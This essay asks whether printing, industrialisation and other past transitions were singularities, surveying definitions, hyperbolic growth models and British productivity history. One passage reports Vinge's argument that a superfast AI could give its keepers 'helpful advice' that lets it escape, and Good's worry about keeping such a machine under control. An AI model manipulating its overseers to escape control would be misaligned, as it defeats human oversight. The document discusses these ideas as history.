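# Was any past technological transition a singularity, and how did disruptive technologies become governable?

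## The claim, and what would count as a singularity

A technological singularity, in the broadest sense, is a change after which earlier trends and models stop working. Most writers use the word for a future event in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves itself faster than people can follow. But earlier technologies, such as printing, steam power and nuclear weapons, also changed how people lived, worked or fought. If one of them was a singularity, societies have already come through one, and historians can study how.

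Masoud Makrehchi, an engineering researcher at Ontario Tech University in Canada, wrote in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) that "no past transition constituted a strict singularity" and that disruptive shifts "eventually became governable through new norms and institutions". He wrote that the past does contain "phase transitions", a term from physics that he uses for "rapid but still governable shifts".

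He therefore expects people to govern AI's median effects (ordinary consequences such as reorganised jobs, biased outputs and misinformation) with familiar tools like audits, technical standards and liability law. But he also thinks AI carries "singularity-class tail risks", which are unlikely but extremely severe outcomes, such as autonomous systems acting against human aims or new weapons built with AI's help. For these he wants capability thresholds, staged deployment, kill-switches and international coordination.

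Seven events make up the historical evidence.

| Event | Date | What changed | Why Makrehchi does not count it as a singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | c. 3200 BCE | People could keep records and contracts outside memory | It spread slowly, over centuries |
| Printing press | 1450s | Copying became cheap, which fed the Reformation and scientific communities | Diffusion and governance took decades |
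| Black Death | 1347–1351 | Labour became scarce and social ranks shifted | It did not permanently alter systems of governance |
| Columbian Exchange | After 1492 | Biological and economic systems joined up across the globe | States and markets absorbed it |
| Industrial Revolution | 18th–19th centuries | Fossil fuels and machines broke old ceilings on growth | It came in waves, within political and resource limits |
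| Nuclear weapons | From 1945 | Civilisation itself came under threat | Ordinary life continued under deterrence and treaties |
| The internet | 1990s–2000s | Communication became almost free | Economics, law and human attention constrained it |

Only five of the seven cases are relevant to a claim about technology. The other two are a plague and the movement of crops, animals and diseases across the Atlantic.

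The last column is a bigger problem, because the grounds for ruling out a singularity change from row to row. Writing is ruled out because it spread slowly, and nuclear weapons because daily life went on. Printing is ruled out because governance "took decades", which is odd evidence that it was governable. Makrehchi never gives a single definition that a reader could apply to every row. He only hints that a singularity would make familiar laws, trends and governance tools obsolete, carry capabilities beyond human control, or concentrate wealth at unprecedented rates.

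The argument is also somewhat circular, because he builds "governable" into the meaning of "phase transition". If a singularity is defined as a shift that nobody could govern, then "there were no singularities" and "every shift became governable" are the same statement, and the first cannot support the second. The claim needs a definition of singularity that leaves out governability, at least to begin with.

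### Where the word came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a usable value, as 1/x does at zero. The mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have applied the word to human history. The evidence is one sentence in an obituary by his friend Stanislaw Ulam, *John von Neumann* (1958). It recalls a conversation about ever faster technological progress, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam did not define the term, and his sentence fits three things von Neumann may have meant: infinitely fast progress, an unknowable future or a loss of command.

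The idea is older than this use of the word. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 generalised the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration". By 1909 he had extended the law to thought and wrongly predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined such a machine as one that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided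 it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good said little more about how to control such a machine.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" to the creation of intelligence greater than human. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that this would happen soon, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Within a few paragraphs, he described the event in three different ways: as progress that would produce still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale", as "a point where our models must be discarded", and as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

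He gave three arguments for the last of these. A mind that ran a million times faster than its keepers would eventually give them "helpful advice" that also let it escape. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competitors would prefer the unsafe version. A law against building such machines would only ensure that somebody else built them first.

Current usage is looser than any of this. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quoted Altman in July as saying "We're now, like, in the singularity". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting that the singularity had begun. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) used the word to mean scientific and technical progress so fast that people struggle to keep up. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*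 (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in December Altman placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity". *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) found that two South African specialists disagreed about whether it had begun even though they used the same test.

### Growth, prediction and control

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, listed nine meanings of "singularity" found in the literature. One is "phase transition", a shift to new forms of organisation. Under that meaning, Makrehchi's contrast between phase transitions and singularities no longer holds, and his seven phase transitions could be seven singularities.

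Sandberg sorted the nine into three main groups: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense cannot have happened yet, because no printing press or steam engine designed its own successor. But the fear attached to it, that people would lose control, also applies to older technologies. Past transitions can therefore be tested for accelerating growth, a failure of prediction and a loss of control.

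In a *growth singularity*, the formula for a growing quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Economists tend to use the word this way: Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, write of "unbounded economic growth in finite time". Ordinary compound interest does not qualify, since money that doubles every ten years is always finite. Each doubling has to take less time than the last. A coin spun on a table rattles faster and faster as it settles, and a simple equation for the rattle reaches infinite speed at the moment the coin lies flat. The real coin stops instead, so the equation no longer describes it at that point. Sandberg similarly argues that an economic model can fit the data well for a long time and still break down before the date when it reaches infinity, because something it left out intervenes. He found few people, if any, who believe in literally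 infinite progress.

A *prediction singularity* is a transition whose aftermath informed people could not have forecast beforehand, even in outline. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* recounts how the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell illustrated the failure of prediction with a watershed. When a raindrop falls on the ridge, a deviation too small to notice decides which of two valleys it will descend into. The definition used here is stricter, because an observer on the ridge can at least name both valleys, while informed people before a prediction singularity could not have named the possible outcomes.

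A *control singularity* is a transition after which people can no longer steer or reverse the process. They may still be able to predict the outcome, just as a diver who has left the board knows where she will land and roughly when, but can't change it.

These examples also show that something can fit one meaning of "singularity" without fitting the others. The coin's rattle runs away, yet an onlooker can forecast its end and stop it with a finger. Nobody can forecast the raindrop's path, but nothing about it accelerates and a cupped hand could carry it to either side. The diver's fall is predictable and involves no runaway growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, observed in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that the strong versions of the meanings used by singularity theorists contradict each other. Anyone who extends a smooth curve to date the arrival of superhuman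 machines, and then to describe technology in 2099, is making a forecast that believers in a prediction horizon call impossible.

Whether "no past transition was a singularity" is true depends heavily on the definition. If a singularity means literally infinite growth, the claim is true but nearly trivial, since no physical quantity becomes infinite. The claim is just as safe on Vinge's definition, because he called superhuman intelligence the essence of the matter and no past invention created any. The best precedent he could find was the rise of humans as other animals might have experienced it. That precedent is not on Makrehchi's list, and it is not reassuring about governability, since humans came to govern the other animals.

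Broader definitions do allow for past singularities. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson used the word for an overwhelming departure from earlier trends and compared the coming one with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which makes a singularity a larger change of a familiar kind. The statistician Cosma Shalizi went further in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), declaring that the Singularity had already happened, that people call it the Industrial Revolution, and that it was over by the close of 1918. His checklist includes unpredictable exponential growth of technology, disorienting changes in human life, and the creation of "vast, inhuman" systems of information-processing and control, by which he meant markets and modern bureaucracies.

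Shalizi and Makrehchi disagree about the nineteenth century. Makrehchi would credit bureaucracies with bringing industry under control, while Shalizi counts those bureaucracies as part of what escaped control. More facts about steam engines would not settle that disagreement. The prediction and control meanings of "singularity" are more useful because evidence can show whether a past transition qualified under them.

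### What "governable" means, and when "eventually" would be false

A *norm* is a shared expectation about conduct that people follow even without formal enforcement, such as the expectation that scientists publish their methods. An *institution* is a lasting body or set of enforced rules, such as an inspectorate, a court doctrine or a treaty. A technology is *governable* if rules that people make, enforce and revise can reduce its main harms. It can be governable even if people can't abolish it or forget how to make it, so the fact that nobody can uninvent printing does not by itself make printing a control singularity.

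A technology can also be governable without being governed. A harm may persist because no rule could reduce it, or because the people who could write such a rule profit from the harm. Only the first case would mean that people had lost the ability to control the technology, though the difference may matter little to those harmed.

The *response lag* is the number of years between the first widely recognised harm and the first rule that measurably reduced it. It starts when the harm is widely recognised, which may be long after the harm begins, and ends with the first rule that worked, which may be the third or fourth that a legislature passed. If people in a country recognise in 1900 that a machine is killing its operators, the legislature passes a law in 1910 that goes unenforced, and deaths fall only after the government appoints inspectors in 1935, the lag is thirty-five years.

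Makrehchi's "eventually" puts no limit on this number, so his statement as it stands is almost impossible to refute. Even after fifty or a hundred years of unchecked harm, a defender could reply that the rule is still on its way. He comes close to setting a deadline only twice. He allows "decades" for printing, and one of his five proposed tests for AI counts it as continuity if labour markets, schools and law adapt "within years". Printing would be a doubtful case of continuity by that second standard.

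The deadline for governing a technology depends on the kind of harm it does. If people can repair the damage or compensate for it, a long lag is expensive and unjust, but the technology can still count as governable once effective rules are in place. Rules have to work before any permanent damage is done, so a thirty-year lag is a failure if the harm becomes irreversible in ten years, whatever laws follow.

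With a deadline of that kind, the claim could turn out false in several ways. The main harm of some technology might keep growing despite generations of serious attempts to regulate it. Or the harm might fall only because buyers moved to a different product or engineers found a safer, cheaper design, in which case the technology became less dangerous without anyone governing it. Rules might also work for a time and then lapse, with the harm returning, so that the technology was governable only for a period. The clearest refutation would be a technology that destroyed the society that built it, but a list of transitions that people survived would exclude any such case.

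## Whether world growth was ever heading to infinity

Growth is the easiest of the three meanings of "singularity" to check, because researchers have estimated the world's population and the total value of the goods and services it produces (gross world product, or GWP) going back ten thousand years and more. Both have tended to grow faster as they got bigger, and several researchers have fitted formulas to them that reach infinity early in this century. If one of those formulas described the real process, then the farming and industrial revolutions were parts of a single acceleration towards a growth singularity. Makrehchi's claim that no past transition was a singularity would then be true only because that acceleration had not yet reached its end.

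### How a quantity reaches infinity on a finite date

Let y be the size of a population or an economy, and let g be its growth rate, the fraction by which it grows in a year. One short formula covers both ordinary and runaway growth:

g = s·y^B

The constant s sets the overall pace, and B sets how strongly growth responds to size. If B is 0, y^B is always 1 and the growth rate stays at s, which is exponential growth. If B is above 0, the growth rate rises as y rises, which is hyperbolic growth. With B = 1, doubling the size of the economy doubles its growth rate. With B = 0.55, it raises the growth rate by about 46%.

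The size at any later time t follows from solving the equation dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), where y₀ is the size today:

y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

The bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero after 1/(B·g) years, where g is today's growth rate. At that point y becomes infinite. An economy growing at 3% today with B = 0.55 reaches infinity in 1/(0.55 × 0.03) years, or about 61.

| Doubling | Its length if B = 0.55 | Years elapsed if B = 0.55 | Years elapsed at a constant 3% |
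|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 19.2 years | 19.2 | 23 |
| 2nd | 13.1 years | 32.3 | 46 |
| 3rd | 9.0 years | 41.3 | 69 |
| 4th | 6.1 years | 47.4 | 92 |
| 10th | 7 months | 59.3 | 231 |
| 20th | 5 days | 60.6 | 462 |

Each doubling uses up about 32% of the remaining time, so infinitely many doublings fit within 61 years. A smaller B only postpones the date. At B = 0.1, the same economy would reach infinity in 333 years.

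Shrinking doubling times prove that growth is accelerating, but they don't prove that it is heading for a singularity. If the first doubling took 20 years, the second half as long, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long and so on, the total time would grow without limit and the economy would never reach infinity. David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) describes a model of roughly this kind by the demographer Ronald Lee, in which growth speeds up forever but the economy stays finite.

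### The prediction for 13 November 2026

The best-known use of the formula is in "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", an article published in *Science* in November 1960 by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They argued that animals that can't communicate mostly compete, so crowding slows their population growth. People can talk and form coalitions, and a larger coalition copes better with nature. They therefore guessed that the growth rate of the human population rises with its size.

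They collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the constants that fitted them best. The result was:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a B of about 1.01, so each doubling takes roughly half of the time left. The formula missed the 24 estimates by about 7% on average. It put the date of infinite population at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. According to the paper, Napoleon could have used the same method to get within 30 years of that date.

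The exact day was a joke, and the eleven-year margin was too wide to single one out. The fraction 0.87 corresponds to mid-November, and November 13 is a Friday in 2026 and was von Foerster's birthday, as the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. Von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that he wanted to draw attention to accelerating growth and to argue for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, for instance through heavy taxes on families with more than two children.

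The formula did well for longer than its reputation suggests. It gives about 2.8 billion people for 1960, when the actual number was about 3 billion. The mathematician Brad Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was still ahead of the formula's prediction. It then quickly fell behind. For 2020 the formula gives about 27 billion, but the actual population was about 7.8 billion.

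The formula's long success was partly luck. It still matched the number of people fairly well in 1994, although its growth rates had stopped matching decades earlier and the process it assumed had already broken down. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), the formula implied growth of about 1.7% a year in 1968, while the population was growing at 2.1%, its highest rate ever. This faster growth put the population above the curve, and it stayed there for a quarter of a century while its growth rate fell and the rate implied by the formula climbed to 3%. By 2020 the formula implied growth of more than 14% a year, and the actual rate was about 1%.

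### The feedback that broke

The economist Michael Kremer gave the most influential account of that process in 1993. In a poor farming society, a better plough or seed produces more food. More children survive, and the population grows until income per person falls back to near subsistence, so over the long run the number of people tracks the level of technology. If each person has the same small chance of making a useful discovery, doubling the population doubles the number of discoveries. Unlike land, an idea can be used by everyone at once, so a larger population doesn't dilute its benefit. A larger population therefore speeds up technical progress, which in turn speeds up population growth.

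Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. According to Roodman, Kremer's estimate of B, using data up to 1960, was 1.22 (standard error 0.112). Taken at face value, that puts B far above zero.

The weak point in the feedback is the step from more income to more people. From the 1960s that step failed across most of the world. Women had 4.97 children on average in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Roodman follows the economist Oded Galor in attributing much of this fall to technology, which made production depend more on educated workers and so led parents to have fewer children and spend more on each. Even without this fall, biology would soon have stopped the hyperbolic growth. The formula implied that the population of 2020 would double in about three and a half years. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, even doubling times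 much shorter than 10 to 20 years would need radical changes in fertility.

Output is a harder case, because an economy can grow by adding machines, schooling and research, even without more births. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano used estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong to work out the successive doublings of world output since the year 0.

| Doubling of world output ended in | Approximate length |
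|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 years |
| 1570 | 600 years |
| 1765 | 200 years |
| 1860 | 100 years |
| 1900 | 40 years |
| 1940 | 40 years |
| 1960 | 20 years |
| 1975 | 15 years |
| 1995 | 20 years |

Output growth accelerated for longer than population growth did, but the time output took to double stopped falling in the 1970s. The next doubling took about 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the fall in births can explain both the long acceleration and the steadier growth in income per person that rich countries have had for the past 150 years. If ideas get harder to find, the number of researchers has to grow just to keep growth constant. While extra output still led to extra people, the number of potential inventors could grow faster and faster, and so could output. Once births fell, extra output no longer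 had this effect, and growth could at best be steady. On this account, hyperbolic growth was real in the pre-industrial and early industrial world and ended for a reason that economists can identify.

### One curve or a few steps

Kremer's account treats ten thousand years as one continuous process. Historians more often describe long periods of similar growth separated by revolutions. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) turns that description into a formula. It fits three exponential growth modes to estimates of world output going back to two million BC. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the foraging mode, every 909 years in the farming mode, and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. None of these curves reaches infinity at any date, and the growth rate rises only when one mode gives way to the next.

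The changeover to farming was the largest of these jumps, making growth nearly 250 times faster. Hanson dates it to about 5000 BC, when farming came to dominate the world economy. Farming populations had by then been growing alongside foragers for several thousand years. In his model, the small farming sector always grew at the farming rate, but world growth changed only when that sector became a large part of the whole. Farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour, so farming replaced foraging fairly abruptly. The later changeover to industry was more gradual because industry and agriculture helped each other.

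The increase was sharp only relative to earlier growth. At one doubling every 909 years, a population grows by about 2% in a thirty-year generation, so nobody alive in 5000 BC could have noticed that human population growth had sped up several hundredfold.

Hanson's model of three growth modes missed the data by 1.7% on average. The best hyperbola missed by 10% and reached infinity in 2004, which was still in the future when he wrote. However, the comparison favored his model because it has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has at most three. A curve with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit better, whether or not it describes the real process.

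Later growth posed a more serious problem for Hanson's model. In his industrial mode, the economy doubles every 6.3 years, or grows about 11% a year, and the world economy has never grown that fast for long. He explained the gap by saying that the world was still in the middle of a slow changeover and would reach the halfway point around 2020. Growth should therefore have risen through the early twenty-first century, but the 19-year doubling after 2000 shows that it didn't. The step model fits the distant past better than the smooth curve does, but neither fits the recent slowdown well.

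Roodman's version of the smooth curve allows for random shocks with lasting effects. A plague that kills a third of the population also delays whatever the dead and their descendants would have invented, but a plain hyperbola treats the Black Death as a temporary deviation. Roodman borrowed a method from finance, where analysts model share prices as a trend plus continual random shocks, and let each shock change the path of GWP from then on. He fitted this random hyperbolic model to GWP from 10,000 BC to 2019 and estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

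Roodman had a computer generate alternative histories from the same starting point. The economy exploded by 3000 BC in one of them and still had not exploded by AD 5000 in others. Actual history ran close to the middle of the range. He had hoped that adding chance would make infinity merely possible, but in the fitted model it was almost certain, with a median date of 2047 and a margin of 16 years either way.

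Roodman also tested whether the industrial revolution could have been one of these accidents. He fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated many paths to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. When he repeated this for later dates, using all the earlier data each time, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, but the four figures since 1990 were low. If the model were right, the actual figures should be scattered evenly across the simulated range, without three very high ones in a row and a later run of low ones. Although Roodman was defending a single curve, he concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

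He still thinks the curve deserves attention, because ordinary economic theory produces it. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and makes one unit of output. It then invests enough to double all four. Twice the workers and machines, each twice as productive, make four units of output. In the next round, the economy adds four units to each input, taking each from two to six, and output rises to 36. A third round gives 1,764. Output has grown fourfold, then ninefold, then 49-fold. The standard model that the economist Robert Solow developed in the 1950s avoids this runaway growth only because Solow assumed that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy spends on it.

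The example also shows why no real economy would reach infinity. Each round takes time, since people have to build the machines and learn the ideas, so only a finite number of rounds can happen by any date, and output stays finite. Roodman, like Sandberg, takes the prediction of infinite output on a certain date as a sign that the formula fails before then. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy shot upwards and then collapsed.

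### How much the ancient figures can bear

All of these models rely on estimates of how many people were alive thousands of years ago. Most people before 1800 lived near subsistence, so researchers estimate early output largely by multiplying population by a subsistence income. Roodman's output figure for 10,000 BC, for example, is 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year each. Output is therefore not an independent check on the population estimates. Kremer and Hanson both used population figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who jokingly admitted, in a passage Roodman quotes, that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

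In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) tested the claim that growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He found very little support for it. Growth did speed up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and a one-off change fitted the evidence at least as well. He also looked for the source of Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC. As far as he could tell, they all derive from a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

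A calculation by Christiano, in reply to Garfinkel, shows how much the evidence for accelerating growth depends on the population estimate for the year 0. By the usual estimates, the population grew about fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have multiplied about 13,000 times, from 4 million people to some 50 billion by the year 0, so growth must have been much slower before that date than after it. But if the estimate for the year 0 is too low, and the population only doubled between then and 1500, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years gives a hundredfold increase, to 400 million people, which is no longer absurd. Christiano thought an error of that size quite possible. He accepted that the evidence for acceleration between the farming and industrial revolutions mostly disappears once researchers allow for it.

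Garfinkel also fitted the formula to population figures up to 1700 and found that B could lie anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes 0, which means exponential growth, but not the value of 1 that Kremer's theory predicts. Roodman replied that this was the wrong test, because any B above 0 eventually leads to infinity, and much of the range is above 0. He is right about the mathematics, but figures that fit a B of 0 as well as a B of 0.4 can't show that the world was heading to infinity. Garfinkel himself put little weight on the result because the data are so poor.

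Roodman also complained that Garfinkel, like Hanson, never stated how large or persistent the random errors around a curve should be. Without that, nobody can say how far the data must depart from a curve to refute it. Roodman did agree that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and he singled out the archaeological studies that Garfinkel collected. These use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough measure of population. They suggest that growth surged in several regions, at different times, when intensive farming began.

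Christiano found those studies less convincing. He suspected that researchers had decided where "intensive farming" began after seeing where the numbers rose, and Garfinkel could not rule that out. Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for this question.

With so little data, Christiano and Garfinkel were mostly arguing about which account was more plausible before looking at the evidence. Christiano preferred the smooth curve with random shocks because it needs fewer assumptions and because growth accelerated more or less continuously after 1500, when the figures are better. He saw little support for the step model beyond a traditional belief in revolutions, which rests on the same guesswork that Garfinkel distrusted. He made an exception for farming, because if total food is the food people find plus the food they make, a real break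 is likely when the second overtakes the first.

Garfinkel answered that the eras differ too much for one formula. Foragers who keep moving can't accumulate much property, while farmers can breed draught animals and clear land. Farming societies, unlike industrial ones, had hardly any organised research and depended on plants and muscles for energy. He also questioned the evidence from after 1500, when potatoes and maize reached Europe, Asia and Africa from the Americas. These crops probably fed a good part of the population increase, and their transfer could happen only once. He concluded that the two accounts were about equally plausible.

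Yakovenko has since offered a compromise between them. He plotted one divided by the population against time, a graph on which hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line falling to zero. From about 1700 to 2000, the points lie close to a straight line that would reach zero in 2030. From 10,000 BC to 3000 BC, he found exponential growth instead, with the population taking about 2,800 years to multiply by 2.7. Growth then sped up gently until around 1700, along a curve that would have reached infinity in 3130.

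So when the industrial era began, the date at which the curve reaches infinity became eleven centuries earlier. If the earlier curve had continued, about 0.8 billion people would be alive today, a tenth of the real number. The early phases rest on the same sort of ancient estimates that Garfinkel distrusts, so their exact shape deserves little confidence. The break around 1700 is more secure because it depends less on those estimates.

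Yakovenko dates the break more convincingly than he explains it. He attributes it to the massive use of fossil fuels, and shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. But coal mattered little to the world economy before the nineteenth century, as Garfinkel noted in his exchange with Christiano, so it can hardly have started a surge in 1700.

His forecast is weaker still. He expects the population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.8 billion by 2062, whereas the United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. His early date comes from the formula he chose to keep the population finite, which puts the peak in the year the hyperbola would have become infinite. The World Bank put the population at 8.06 billion in 2023. At growth of only 0.8% a year, it would have passed his maximum early in 2026, four years before his predicted peak.

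### What the record leaves open

Growth certainly accelerated. World output once took a thousand years or more to double and now takes about twenty, a difference too large for any plausible error in the ancient figures to explain. Between the beginning of farming and about 1700, population growth may have accelerated gently throughout, stayed roughly steady, or come in regional surges that cancelled out. Nobody can rule out any of these with the existing numbers.

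No series reached a singularity either. The doublings of world output stopped getting shorter in the 1970s, and the world's population fell behind its hyperbola in the 1990s. The projected date of infinity depended heavily on who fitted the curve, ranging from 2004 for Hanson's rejected hyperbola to 2026 for von Foerster, 2030 for Yakovenko and 2047 for Roodman. In the strict growth sense of "singularity", therefore, Makrehchi is right about the past. In the broad sense, a change after which earlier trends no longer hold, the industrial era is a strong candidate and farming is probably another. The industrial era left the world with ten times as many people as Yakovenko's earlier trend implied.

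Growth could still jump even if it does not follow a hyperbola. Hanson's model has no date at which growth becomes infinite, yet it gives the most dramatic forecast. He suggested that some ways of growing become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology. Each starts in a small sector that barely affects total growth. A sector that makes up a thousandth of the economy and doubles every year adds only a tenth of a percentage point to growth in its first year. If the rest of the economy grows at 3%, that sector is larger than everything else within eleven years. A long record of steady growth would therefore give little warning of a jump.

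Hanson then assumed that the next jump would resemble the earlier ones. Each mode had grown well over a hundred times faster than the one before, so in the next mode the economy would double about every two weeks. In his example, the new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he kept a slightly milder version of the forecast, with output doubling every month or faster within a century or so. Roodman pointed out that the same reasoning could extend to later jumps. If each mode is a hundred times faster than the last and ends after a similar amount of growth, the following one arrives within days, and the jumps add up to a singularity in finite time. Hanson thought physical limits would stop growth before then.

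This is a long way to extrapolate from two changeovers, or three if one includes an earlier era of slow growth in animal brains, as Hanson sometimes did. He admitted that the timing was less reliable than the speed. When he refitted his model using only data up to 1900, it put the changeover to industry some forty years later than the full data did. The speed is doubtful too, because he calculated it from an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world has not yet reached. Still, the steady growth of the past century can't refute him, since on his account the farming era also looked steady until it ended. An economy could double in weeks only if it no longer had to wait for people to grow up and learn a trade. In the 1990s, Hanson mentioned computers that could replace most human labour as a way this might happen.

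## How suddenly past inventions changed society, and whether anyone foresaw it

In Britain, where the Industrial Revolution began, growth picked up so gradually that economic historians have had to lower their estimates of it sharply. The transition still looks abrupt on a graph covering ten thousand years.

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole overestimated the growth of real output in the early nineteenth century because they used an unsuitable price index to adjust total income for changing prices. Many later historians relied on their estimates, published in 1962. In *British Industrialization Before 1841*, Harley compiled new indices of industrial production and found that industry had grown about a third more slowly than earlier estimates indicated. Slower growth to the same nineteenth-century level meant a higher starting point, so Harley concluded that industrial output in the mid-eighteenth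 century was nearly twice the accepted figure.

Harley and the economic historian Nicholas Crafts restated the case in 1992. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, updated the series with newer data, which lower the estimate of growth in the first three decades of the nineteenth century a little further.

| Period | Growth in British output (% a year) | Growth in output per hour worked (% a year) |
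|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.85 | −0.01 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 0.46 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 0.29 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 1.11 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.38 | 2.06 |

In the older estimates, output per worker grew by 1.3% a year between 1801 and 1830, or almost 50% in total. In the new figures, output per hour grew by only about 9% over the same period. The data on working hours are shaky, but in one alternative series, hours rose so much after 1760 that output per hour would have fallen until 1800, making the start even slower. In a later review, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, Crafts (2021) again found a gradual acceleration and no sudden "take-off", a term the economist W. W. Rostow had made popular.

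Growth was slow because the famous inventions affected only a small part of the economy. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but Crafts estimates that steam added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830, or less than 1.5% over the whole seventy years. Productivity grew fastest after 1856, nearly ninety years after Watt's patent.

Some researchers still describe a sudden takeoff. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) assumes that people invent by modifying one existing good or combining up to four, and that each attempt has a small, fixed chance of success. Ten goods make 210 possible sets of four, while a hundred make 3.9 million. In the model, the variety of goods therefore hardly changes for millennia and then explodes, even though the process of invention stays the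 same. But Koppl and his colleagues chose the model's settings to match world output since AD 1, so the good match is weak evidence for the model. Their income figures also rise less abruptly than "takeoff" suggests. Average world income ranged from about $450 to $700 a year (in 1990 dollars) before the Industrial Revolution, and was still only about $870 in 1870.

### Why the dynamo took forty years

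Economists call steam a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used across most of the economy and prompts further inventions. Such technologies can take decades to spread from first use to common use. The economic historian Paul David explained why in a 1990 article about the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity.

History News Network reports that electric light bulbs were available by 1879 and that New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet around 1900, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power, according to figures from David's article given in *The dynamo, the computer and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!).

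A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Builders stacked the floors around it and braced the walls to carry the heavy overhead shafting. When factory owners first bought electric motors, they mostly kept this layout. Under "group drive", each motor turned one section of the old shafting to run a group of machines, so the work stayed much as before.

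The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Engineers could then place machines on a single floor in the order of the work, so materials moved faster and did not have to double back. Buildings could be lighter without the shafting, and a manager could alter one department without stopping the whole plant. But this required a new factory, and while the old one still worked, replacing it was rarely profitable. Electricity from power stations also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914, partly because regional utilities escaped regulation by individual towns and could build larger networks.

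*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that electricity's share of factory power in the United States rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. In the same decade, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital combined grew by more than 5% a year, after three decades of growth below 1%. The surge reached 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Electricity is one candidate, and the rising cost of labour is another. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70% more, relative to other prices, than it had a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to reorganise work while they rewired their factories.

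David thought computers were following the same path. In 1987 Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (2000) replied in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that a new general-purpose technology also needs new equipment, skills, forms of organisation and property, and regulations, which typically take "decades, rather than years" to put in place.

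If David is right, the institutions that Makrehchi credits with making technologies governable often also helped make those technologies useful, and people had decades to develop these institutions. This holds only for technologies that have to spread widely before they matter. If a few copies of a technology are enough to change the world, it can do so without that delay.

### Inventions that jumped ahead of the trend

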